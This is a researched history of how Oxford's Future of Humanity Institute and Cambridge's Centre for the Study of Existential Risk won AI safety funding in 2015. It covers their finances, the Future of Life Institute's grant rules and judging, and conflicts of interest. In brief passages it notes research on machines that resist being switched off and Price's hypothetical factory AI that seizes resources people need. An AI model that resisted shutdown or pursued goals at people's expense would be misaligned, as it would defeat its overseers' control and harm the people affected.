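# How philosophers at Oxford and Cambridge won funding for AI safety research in 2015

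## Who were the philosophers, and what posts did they have before 2015?

In 2015 two groups of academics in England, each led by a philosopher, won large grants to study how artificial intelligence might affect humanity in the long run. In July the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge won £1 million for a joint research centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In December the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

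The philosophers were Nick Bostrom, who had directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) since 2005, and Huw Price, who came to Cambridge in 2011 and founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training, helped to manage FHI and then ran CSER. Price's professorship did not depend on grants, while Bostrom, who was also a professor, relied on a succession of them.

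### The claim about machine intelligence

They argued that people could build machines more capable than themselves within this century, and that such machines could be disastrous if their goals were wrong. Bostrom calls such a machine a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. In a talk hosted on the subtitling site Amara, he argues that fairly minor biological changes produced the human mind and made all human achievements possible, so another change in whatever does the thinking could matter enormously. Price (2013) made a similar argument in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times. He argued that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which is limited by biological accidents, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. Technology will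 probably get round these limits, and the human advantage in intelligence will then no longer be fixed. A machine could be dangerous without being malicious, and Price's example is an automated furniture factory that finds it can raise output by taking over resources people need to survive. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that a system creative enough to achieve a goal may do so in a way its designers never foresaw, and that it is very hard to specify the goal carefully enough to prevent this.

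Price told sceptics that even if a computer can never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, that is little comfort so long as it can control the environment better than people do. To those who cited AI's poor record up to then, he replied that the brain is a working example open to inspection, and he challenged them to name the point in evolution that no machine could pass. He allowed that biology might already have hit a maximum, or that the brain might stay too hard to understand. His argument gave no date, but Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to surveys in which many experts thought mid-century possible, while admitting that ten experts would give ten different answers. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Artificial intelligence*, rejected talk of AI "taking over". She argued that AI makes people smarter and that the question is whether people can go on regulating themselves, which she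 thought they had so far done fairly well. If she is right, AI safety is mostly a matter of ordinary engineering and regulation, and the case for separate institutes to study it is much weaker.

### Bostrom's institute at Oxford

Bostrom, a Swede, studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience before finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists two years of teaching at Yale and then, from 2003 to 2005, a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. As the fellowship ended, James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at first for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports institute lore that the university seated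 Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner.

At first, the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, all on temporary contracts. Sandberg, one of those researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Much of the early work concerned human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008, in which FHI and a neighbouring Oxford ethics centre studied ways of improving cognition. The researchers delivered what the funder required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more.

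Bostrom's interest in enhancement went beyond his paid work. He had co-founded an international association of transhumanists, people who want to radically improve human biology, in 1997, and he co-edited an academic book on enhancement in 2009. FHI moved away from the subject from about 2010 because, according to Sandberg, it had come to seem less important than catastrophic risks and AI.

FHI tried to persuade particular groups of people that a neglected subject deserved their time. Its staff helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. They ran a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and one on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke and participants got an early manuscript of Bostrom's next book. They also advised the British government and sought press coverage. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead,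 2014), an interview by one FHI employee with another about the institute's finances, mentions a journalist whom FHI flew in and who then gave its work a lot of attention, some of it in the Atlantic. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted money to do more of that.

The book began in 2009 as a general study of existential risk. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and in 2014 Oxford University Press published the result as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates praised it publicly, as did Elon Musk, who would give money for the July 2015 grant. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Ough also reports that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the period, considered it important. Most of its famous admirers, though, worked in technology. An academic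 from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers, with whom FHI later fell out, did not seem to think much of the institute.

The book may have brought in the money. Sandberg says that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success, and Oxford also linked the institute's growth in 2015 to the book in its press release. Both had reason to credit the book, but the dates and Musk's part are consistent with their account. The New Yorker profile that many people remember came out only in November 2015, too late to have influenced the July award.

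### Price, Tallinn and the centre at Cambridge

Price came to the subject late and more or less by chance. He had written books on truth and the direction of time, and he held a chair at Sydney, as ACOLA's *Professor Huw Price* records. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price knew the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves and far surpass people, but he had never met anyone so worried by it, least of all someone with a career in software.

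Price is the only source for the taxi ride, but Tallinn's opinions that week are recorded elsewhere. A post on the physics blog Backreaction, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), describes his talk at a Copenhagen conference the day before. He told the audience that AIs superior to humans would wipe humans out, and he wished more people would think about the risk.

Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. Rees was master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, and he had long worried about technology, chiefly biotechnology. Price thought he could be a "catalyst" between the two men and their circles. The three announced CSER in November 2012, and Price's New York Times essay appeared two months later. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), a popular article published in August 2012, had already discussed whether people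 should treat AI like a suspicious package.

The essay is a mild piece of persuasion. Price writes that he has not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. All he asks the reader to accept is that nobody has good grounds for confidence that things will go well, and he borrows Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is sensible to wear even if a crash is unlikely. The comparison flatters the proposal somewhat. Seat belts are cheap and have a long record of saving lives, whereas nobody in 2013 could show that a research centre would make AI any safer. (Price does concede that seat belts occasionally make things worse.)

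CSER's founders had announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's progress report the following year, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. After the announcement, Price contacted FHI, and in January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council to fund CSER's first research programme for five years. CSER reported that the bid passed two rounds but failed in the last. An existing humanities centre at Cambridge hosted CSER.

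Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of the work of turning the announcement into an organisation. He had come to Oxford in 2011, while finishing a doctorate on the evolution of genomes, to manage a programme on future technology that Bostrom directed. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a management post at FHI from September 2013 and the directorship of CSER from October 2014, with some months of overlap.

### How the two groups paid for their work

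A permanent academic post in Britain has no end date, and the university commits to paying for it after any grant runs out. A fixed-term post ends on a set date, usually when its grant ends. To illustrate how a philosophy faculty thinks about permanent posts, Bostrom told Ough that it has somebody to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires in 40 years it will hire somebody else to teach it. Grants are much shorter. Each has a principal investigator, who leads the project and is accountable to the funder, and the university keeps a share of the money, called the overhead, for its general running costs.

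According to Beckstead's interview, one FHI researcher cost about £55,000 a year in 2014. That covered salary, pension, national insurance, office rent and bare essentials, including an £8,000 infrastructure charge that went to the university. With travel, workshops and a share of the administrators' time, the figure was £77,000. At that rate, nine researchers would cost £693,000, close to FHI's annual budget of about £700,000. Researchers on government research-council grants cost considerably more, because those grants had to cover the university's full costs. FHI could usually get that rule waived for gifts, so a gift paid for more of a researcher's time than a grant of the same size.

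The main sums before 2015 come from Bostrom for FHI and from Beckstead for CSER:

| Group | Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | James Martin, seed grant | $1,632,000 | from 2005 |
| FHI | Private donor | $300,000 | 2005 |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School, extensions | £417,000 | 2009–2012 |
| FHI | Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | £1,200,000 | 2011–2014 |
| FHI | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £900,000 | 2013–2016 |
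| CSER | Jaan Tallinn, seed gift | £60,000 | by 2013 |
| CSER | Further funding | £24,000 | by April 2014 |
| CSER | Pledge | £50,000 a year | three years expected |

The Oxford figures are consistent. Sandberg puts the Martin School's support for FHI from 2006 to 2012 at £1.3 million. Subtracting the £417,000 in extensions leaves about £883,000 for the seed grant, which matches the dollar figure at roughly the 2005 exchange rate. Bostrom lists $3 million for the European enhancement project as a whole, but it is unclear how much of that reached FHI. Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's income up to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors, which leaves nothing from the European Union. The neighbouring ethics centre may have held the grant. If so, enhancement research brought FHI less money than its place in the institute's early work suggests, and the clearest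 case of work done for a funder is the later study of insurance industry risk for Amlin, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit.

By April 2014 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had 12 staff but no guaranteed grant after April 2016. More than 80% of its income came from two projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. Its reserves of about £100,000 would have covered less than two months' spending, and it had recently drawn on them to keep two researchers on between grants.

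CSER had no research staff. Tallinn's £60,000 paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some administration, a website, workshops and travel. The extra £24,000 let him move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. Even the pledge of £50,000 a year was £20,000 short of the annual cost of one postdoctoral researcher. Funding soon grew, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists the 2015 award with Oxford and another £2.9 million in research projects on technological risk.

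### Who already had a secure post

Price's post at Cambridge appears to have been permanent. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2011), in the university's official journal, announced his election as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy from 1 October 2011 and gave no end date. The journal prints end dates for posts that have them. In its *Vacancies, Appointments, etc* (2010), heads of department have terms of a few years and affiliated lecturers hold their title for one or two, while ordinary lecturers have their jobs "until the retiring age". The same 2010 list invited applications for the professorship on the retirement of Simon Blackburn. The chair dates from 1896, and G. E. Moore, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe all held it, according to Exeter College's *Visiting Fellow named Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge University*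 (2020).

Bostrom's professorship was a title added to another job, not a chair like Price's. His faculty profile from the University of Oxford calls him "Professor in the Faculty of Philosophy", but a staff-records guide from the University of Oxford distinguishes statutory professors, who hold chairs, from titular professors, who have the title in addition to another job, which may be in research. Bostrom got his title in 2008 through the annual exercise that confers titular professorships. The University of Oxford's *Recognition of Distinction* states that the title does not affect a person's duties, and guidance from one of the university's divisions adds that it does not change the underlying role or pay grade. Those rules are more recent than 2008, but the exercise seems to have worked the same way then. Oxford DPIR's *University Recognition of Distinction Exercise 2007-2008* (2008),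 from the politics department, congratulates existing colleagues on their new titles and mentions no new jobs.

A titular professor can still hold a permanent post. Oxford's philosophy faculty later advertised such a post on PhilJobs, in *Associate Professorship (or Professorship) in Philosophy*. The title of full professor would add £2,804 a year to the salary without changing the duties. The evidence suggests that Bostrom did not have a permanent post. In April 2014 his salary came from a project that was due to end in August 2015, and FHI had found no replacement funding. This evidence concerns who paid him, not the wording of his contract, but a university that had undertaken to pay his salary would not have left his institute looking for the money.

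None of the others had a permanent university job, though only Ó hÉigeartaigh needed one. Rees had retired from his chair and was an emeritus professor. Tallinn was a donor who had made a fortune in software. Ó hÉigeartaigh's salary at CSER came from the gifts and grants he was raising himself.

The two philosophers therefore had different uses for a grant. CSER's seed money covered some of its leaders' travel, and Price's chair paid his salary. FHI also had to find money for its director's salary, and a professor cost much more to employ than an ordinary researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that replacing that money was a high priority.

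## What did the Future of Life Institute offer in 2015, and on what terms?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity founded in 2014 and run entirely by volunteers, offered about $6 million for the kind of research that FHI and CSER wanted to do. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded CSER. In three weeks FLI held a conference, published an open letter, received a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk and issued a call for proposals.

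### From the conference to the call

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law and ethics, and how and when people might create human-level AI. On the Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh were there, as were several of FHI's researchers. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. CSER helped organise the conference and Tallinn paid for it, according to CSER (2015).

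Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit working on AI safety, thought the conference was the turning point for the subject. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalls that he had expected to spend it answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous, but people quickly agreed that there was a lot of work to do. Soares had reasons to be enthusiastic, since MIRI had just won $300,000 from FLI and was opening a fundraiser the next day. The organisers had also chosen the guests, but these included the presidents of two of the main AI societies and the founders of DeepMind, and many of the guests signed a public letter within a week.

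CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports more than 70 signatories, including all three founders of CSER. The list eventually passed 11,000 names. The version of the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The letter was easy to sign, since it recommends research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do" and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, so a signature is weak evidence that somebody shared Bostrom's fears.

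Those fears do appear in the list of research priorities that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) begin the version published later that year, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with unemployment and self-driving cars. They go on to machines that resist being switched off, where they cite Bostrom's book. They argue that a modest investment makes sense even if the chance of very capable AI is only "nonnegligible", just as people insure a house without expecting it to burn down. This is close to Price's argument about seat belts. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, and in the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) he was delighted that AI researchers were accepting ideas the institute had been "pushing for so hard".

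Musk announced his donation on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as agreeing with the leading researchers who thought safety important. He almost certainly thought so before the letter, since he had already praised *Superintelligence* and was an adviser to CSER. The letter probably reassured him that there were serious scientists to fund.

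FLI would distribute Musk's money through an open competition, so FHI and CSER had to apply like everyone else. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Donates $10M To Help Save Humankind From The Robots* (2015) quotes Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, promising that the best ideas would win wherever they came from. It also reports that most of the money would go to AI researchers, which may have put FHI and CSER at a disadvantage because philosophers led both groups.

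### What an applicant had to send

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, and *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gives the full text. The first round offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years, starting on 1 September 2015. FLI kept the other $4 million for whichever areas turned out best, and its 2018 announcements describe a second round funded from the same pledge.

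There were two kinds of award:

| | Project grant | Center grant |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $100,000–500,000 | $500,000–1.5 million |
| Purpose | One focused study by a small group | Founding a research centre, at one institution or several |
| Subject | Anything that makes AI more robust or beneficial | AI policy, including forecasting |
| First summary | 300–500 words | 500–1,000 words |
| Full research description | Up to 15 pages | Up to 20 pages |
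| Passing money on to other institutions | Discouraged | Acceptable |
| Feedback on the first proposal | Usually little | Probably a lot |

The questions and answers in the Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* allowed applicants to ask for any amount, even outside the expected grant sizes. However, reviewers would judge the likely benefit per dollar and could suggest cuts.

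The first proposals were due on 1 March, 38 days after the call. At this stage FLI asked for little more than the summary, up to 200 words on the budget, and the principal investigator's CV. Applicants for a center grant added short biographies of their partners. A panel would choose the best proposals and invite full versions around 21 March, due on 17 May. Full proposals had to include the research description, a detailed budget, a list of all the team's other funding (including pending applications), and the names of three referees. Outside experts would then review the proposals in confidence, a panel would rank them, and FLI would announce the winners around 1 July.

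This was a tight schedule for anyone planning a new centre, but FHI and CSER had already written a joint bid to the European Research Council two years earlier. They also had a reason to apply together again. FLI would invite only one full proposal from any "closely associated group of applicants", and it might have counted the two allied institutes as one group if they had bid separately for a policy centre. A joint bid was eligible because a centre grant could cover several universities.

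British universities could apply, but a winner outside the United States had to show that it was equivalent to an American non-profit by providing a charter, a list of key staff and board members, and a signed affidavit. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation would send the money to the university from a fund that FLI advised.

FLI capped university overhead at 15%, which would leave roughly $1.3 million of the largest center grant for research. It promoted this cap in an email to applicants, reproduced in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), saying that a $250,000 grant should pay for as much research as a significantly larger one from the US government. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, followed the competition closely because Open Philanthropy was considering adding money. It found that some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate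 the cap with their universities.

FHI probably had less trouble here than most. Oxford's infrastructure charge was already about 15% of a researcher's basic cost, and the university usually waived its full-cost rule for gifts. But a competitive grant that required annual reports might not have counted as a gift, and office rent came on top of the charge.

### "Topical" and "impactful"

Reviewers had to judge whether a proposal was "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial and not simply more capable, and whether the research would still be useful if AI went far beyond its abilities at the time. FLI gave priority to research that met the second test. Such research could deal with advanced AI directly or tackle a present-day problem whose solution looked like a first step. FLI was also blunter here than in the letter, writing that machines might replace humans "altogether"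 and that creating human-level AI could be the last event in human history.

To be "impactful", a proposal had to promise a lot of good per dollar. FLI listed eight things for reviewers to consider, including originality, feasibility, the team's qualifications, plans to reach the public and the part a grant might play in somebody's career. Another was the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of working counted as much as a certain success that mattered a tenth as much. This helped applicants with speculative ideas about very large risks, and most of FHI's work was of that kind.

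FLI also wanted to fund research that was too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream for bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. It told applicants that a rigorous proposal suited to FLI would generally be a poor candidate for those funders, and vice versa. FLI said it would reject proposals from AI researchers who had just relabelled their existing work, which it called "fishing for money", and would refuse to renew any it had funded by mistake.

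Much of this came from a physics funder, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi). Tegmark and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, who also helped to run FLI, had launched it in 2006 to support research on the deepest questions about the universe. One of FQXi's calls, excerpted in Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, has nearly the same sentence about conventional funders and the same test of impact per dollar. FQXi's *Zenith Grants* shows that it also used a fund at the same community foundation. Having this template probably explains how a group of volunteers could publish such detailed rules a week after Musk's announcement.

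In a 2006 guest post on the blog Cosmic Variance, Aguirre complained that national funders tend to avoid research that is risky or "too philosophical". He and Tegmark had spent nine years funding such research before they did the same for AI, which helps to explain why the rules suited philosophers.

### Why the centre had to study policy

FLI would consider project grants for almost anything relevant, from proofs that software meets its specification to summer schools for graduate students. It invited center grants on one subject only, AI policy, with forecasting as part of it. Any centre had to address three questions:

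1. Which policies are worth studying? A policy might apply worldwide, in one country or inside one organisation. It might be a law or a voluntary guideline, and it might cover software, hardware, projects or individuals.
2. How should people judge a policy? FLI suggested asking, for example, whether anyone could check and enforce it, how far it would reduce risk, whether it would hold back useful technology, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed.
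3. Which policies come out best? FLI expected this to be most of the work, and it wanted detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under different policies.

The first two questions in the centre's task come almost word for word from the article by Russell and colleagues, a research agenda that a researcher at FHI had helped to write. Bostrom's group therefore knew the thinking behind the questions unusually well. This does not mean that FLI designed the competition for FHI, since policy was a small part of a long document.

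If the call had been for a centre on algorithms, FHI and CSER would have competed with large computer science departments, which had far more people who could build and test software. The policy questions required different skills. Hardly anyone had tried to regulate advanced AI, so a centre would have to work out what the options were, decide what makes one better than another, and weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits of faster progress. Philosophers are used to arguments like these, and Bostrom's book ends with chapters on strategy.

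The third question suited philosophers less well, because forecasting a policy's effects requires some knowledge of how governments and companies behave, and a law school or politics department could reasonably have claimed to know more about that. Soon after the conference, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, that these problems needed technical experts, lawyers, economists, policymakers and philosophers to work together. He hoped to run a centre of this sort, and the call favoured the approach too, since a center grant could pay for people in several institutions. FHI's main advantage over a conventional policy school was that it had spent years thinking about machines that did not yet exist, which FLI had made a priority.

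There was not much money for policy. FLI expected, "very roughly", to divide the round as follows:

| Area | Share | Amount out of $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | $3 million |
| Policy | 20% | $1.2 million |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | $900,000 |
| Education | 15% | $900,000 |

The policy share was $1.2 million, less than the $1.5 million maximum for a single centre, which was a quarter of the entire round. It could pay for one substantial centre or two small ones. FLI left room to award the maximum by saying that the final split would depend on the number and quality of applications. At about $1.50 to the pound, the policy share was worth £800,000, enough to employ three or four researchers for three years at FHI's cost of £77,000 a year each.

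Musk's conditions made a three-year centre more attractive. GiveWell reports that FLI had to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year, so every one- or two-year project made it harder to use the whole budget. A centre that needed the same amount each year for three years avoided this problem.

### Who could apply, and how long the jobs would last

A principal investigator needed no doctorate, no publications and no university job. Reviewers would take qualifications into account, but FLI encouraged independent researchers and people from industry to apply. Researchers at universities could lead a grant only if their institution allowed it, and their full proposal needed the signatures of the head of department and "a department host with a post exceeding the duration of the grant".

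The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 31 August 2018 as the end of the multi-year grants, so the host needed a job that would last past that date. Price's chair easily met this condition, but the project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end just before FLI's grants began. Unless Oxford had found other money for him by the time of the bid, he would presumably have needed a colleague with a more secure post to act as host.

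The rule ensured that somebody would remain responsible for the grant, but it did not protect the people whom the grant would employ. A university did not have to share the cost of their salaries or promise to keep any of them after August 2018. Even the three years of funding were uncertain, because a committee would review each grant annually and could raise, cut or stop it. FLI warned applicants that the committee would probably not renew some grants.

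FLI's preference for unconventional research made the problem worse. If a project suited FLI because ordinary funders would not support it, its staff could not expect those funders to take over when the grant ended. They would need another sympathetic donor, or a university willing to pay them from its own budget. CSER's application to the European Research Council narrowly failed, which suggests that FLI and conventional funders did not differ quite so sharply in what they would support.

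Physicists had raised the same difficulty with FQXi nine years earlier. In the comments under Aguirre's post, a graduate student argued that young researchers avoid speculative questions because they fear being denied tenure, and that no amount of grant money would persuade him to take the risk before he had tenure. Another reader thought the grants were too small to make up for the damage a failed project could do to a career. Aguirre accepted that funding could not remove the risk, but he thought the recognition that comes with a grant could be invaluable. The value of that recognition depends on whether the people who make permanent appointments respect the funder, and in 2015 FLI was running its first grant competition.

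## How were the nearly 300 applications judged, and was the judging fair?

Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and 37 of them, or about one in eight, won grants. FLI announced the winners on 1 July 2015 and put the total at about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), so FLI awarded about 7% of the amount requested.

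The joint bid from FHI and CSER won the largest award. Both institutes had close ties to the people behind the competition, so one could reasonably ask whether their bid was judged more leniently than the others.

### From first proposals to awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) allowed about three weeks for judging the first round. It told applicants that the reviewers were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry, but it kept their names secret. According to the annual report, there were 16 grant reviewers. If they were the only reviewers in the first round, and two of them read each proposal, each had nearly 40 to read, which was feasible with such short proposals.

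Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and then a panel met in late June to rank them and settle the budgets. FLI announced the awards on 1 July, but they were formally recommendations. The fund that held the money made its own checks before paying out on 1 September.

There were 32 project grants, four grants for conferences and education, and one center grant of $1.5 million for FHI and CSER. The median project grant was about $130,000. Ten were below the usual minimum of $100,000, and none came near the usual maximum of $500,000. The awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, but the total given there is $7.1 million, with no explanation for the difference.

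FLI published the winners' names but kept the rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the joint bid with any rivals it had. They have to judge the round's fairness from the procedure and the list of winners.

### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk's money for this round was capped at $6 million, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, which together with Musk's money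 was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy also cared about the competition itself, which was the first formal one in the field. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy did not want talented applicants to lose interest in AI safety after FLI turned them down.

Musk's rule that FLI must spend $2 million in each of three years caused a separate problem. Applicants generally asked for the same amount every year, and most projects were to start together in September 2015. A small invented budget shows what happens. Suppose a donor gives $270,000, to be spent at $90,000 a year, and the organisers choose one three-year project and one that lasts a year:

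| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed spending | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $270,000 |
| Project A, three years | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Project B, one year | $30,000 | – | – | $30,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The first year's budget is full, so no other project can start, and $60,000 goes unspent. If Project B agrees to spread its $30,000 over three years, the two projects cost $70,000 a year, and a third project at $20,000 a year would use up the rest of the budget. Or a second donor can pay for Project B.

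Open Philanthropy could pay for short projects with its own money, which the rule didn't cover, and Lempel helped redesign other budgets to run for longer. Many applicants accepted the change. In a review of the grant published in 2017, Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without his help.

The same review estimates that about eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy's contribution comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average project grant, so the estimate is plausible. Without those eight, the success rate would have been about one in ten. Without the contribution, though, FLI might still have funded some of them by reducing other awards.

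### Amodei's part in the judging

Open Philanthropy admits that it considered the grant largely because it hoped FLI would give a potential funder a larger role in the process. FLI did, and Amodei joined the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these 10 would have failed without his support. Four won grants, and the panel rejected four. The other two either failed at the same stage or had already withdrawn.

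Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei had improved the judging. They are weak evidence of that, because he seems to have sat on the panel that awarded them. But most of the proposals he rescued got nothing, so the panel did not simply follow his advice.

A donor is entitled to choose what it pays for, but Open Philanthropy had not yet committed any money when Amodei was influencing the choice, and some applicants presumably lost their places to the ones he supported. FLI was also asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals. After the first round, FLI passed on an estimate, based on a poll of the reviewers, of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

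### The case that insiders were favoured

Daniel Dewey had the most serious conflict of interest. He was a researcher at FHI, which entered the competition and won more than anyone else, and GiveWell describes him as "highly involved in administering" it. He had also co-written the agenda behind FLI's policy questions. Applicants for project grants sent him their queries. The 2017 review reports the impression he took away from the panel's meetings, so he attended at least some of them.

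He was one of several people with a foot on both sides. GiveWell disclosed most of the ties in this table when it published its account of the grant in August 2015:

| Person | Role on the funding side | Tie to an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Helped FLI run the competition | Research fellow at FHI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of FLI | Co-founder of CSER |
| Elon Musk | Main donor | Adviser to CSER |
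| Nick Beckstead | Took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions | Former employee and current research associate of FHI; trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Research analyst at GiveWell | Former executive director of MIRI |
| Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman | Research analysts at GiveWell | Shared a house with MIRI's director, Nate Soares |

Beckstead, who had interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh about FHI's finances, was also a friend of Dewey's. GiveWell mentions further ties without giving names, including those of one applicant who was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and five who were current or former employees or associates of FHI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also co-wrote the research agenda, won the largest project grant, $342,727. Conn (2015), in FLI's newsletter *2015*, lists him as a member of FLI's scientific advisory board.

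Some of the winners also funded one another. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanks FHI for $8,700 and FLI for $49,310. Both sums went towards the same small forecasting project, which had applied through MIRI.

Applicants with ties to the organisers did well. MIRI won funding for both of its proposals, in a competition where one in eight applications succeeded. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, won $119,670. Together with the joint centre, these two organisations received $1.9 million, or 29% of the money in FLI's list of awards. The insiders' true share was higher, since this figure leaves out Russell and some of FHI's associates.

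Fair judging could have produced the same result. FHI and MIRI had spent years on the kind of long-term research that FLI prioritized, so their proposals were probably better prepared than those of a professor who had first encountered the subject in January. But people close to FHI and MIRI had also helped decide what the priority should be, so the criteria gave these groups an advantage even if every reviewer was scrupulous.

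The grant to the joint centre made up most of the 29%. Of the remaining $5.2 million, MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism received only about 8%. University computer scientists received most of the rest, including the presidents of two of the field's main organisations, Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, neither of whom needed a favour from FHI. So the charge of favouritism is much stronger against the award to the joint centre than against the round as a whole.

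### The safeguards and Open Philanthropy's reply

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) guarded against favouritism mainly by using outside reviewers, followed by a panel that ranked the proposals. Open Philanthropy provided a further, partial check, because FLI showed it every proposal and the panel's written reports. In its call for proposals, FLI compared its peer review with that of the major US science agencies, which normally keep people away from bids by their own employer. Dewey may well have stood aside when the panel discussed FHI, but neither FLI's published rules nor GiveWell's account mentions whether he did, though this would have been easy to include.

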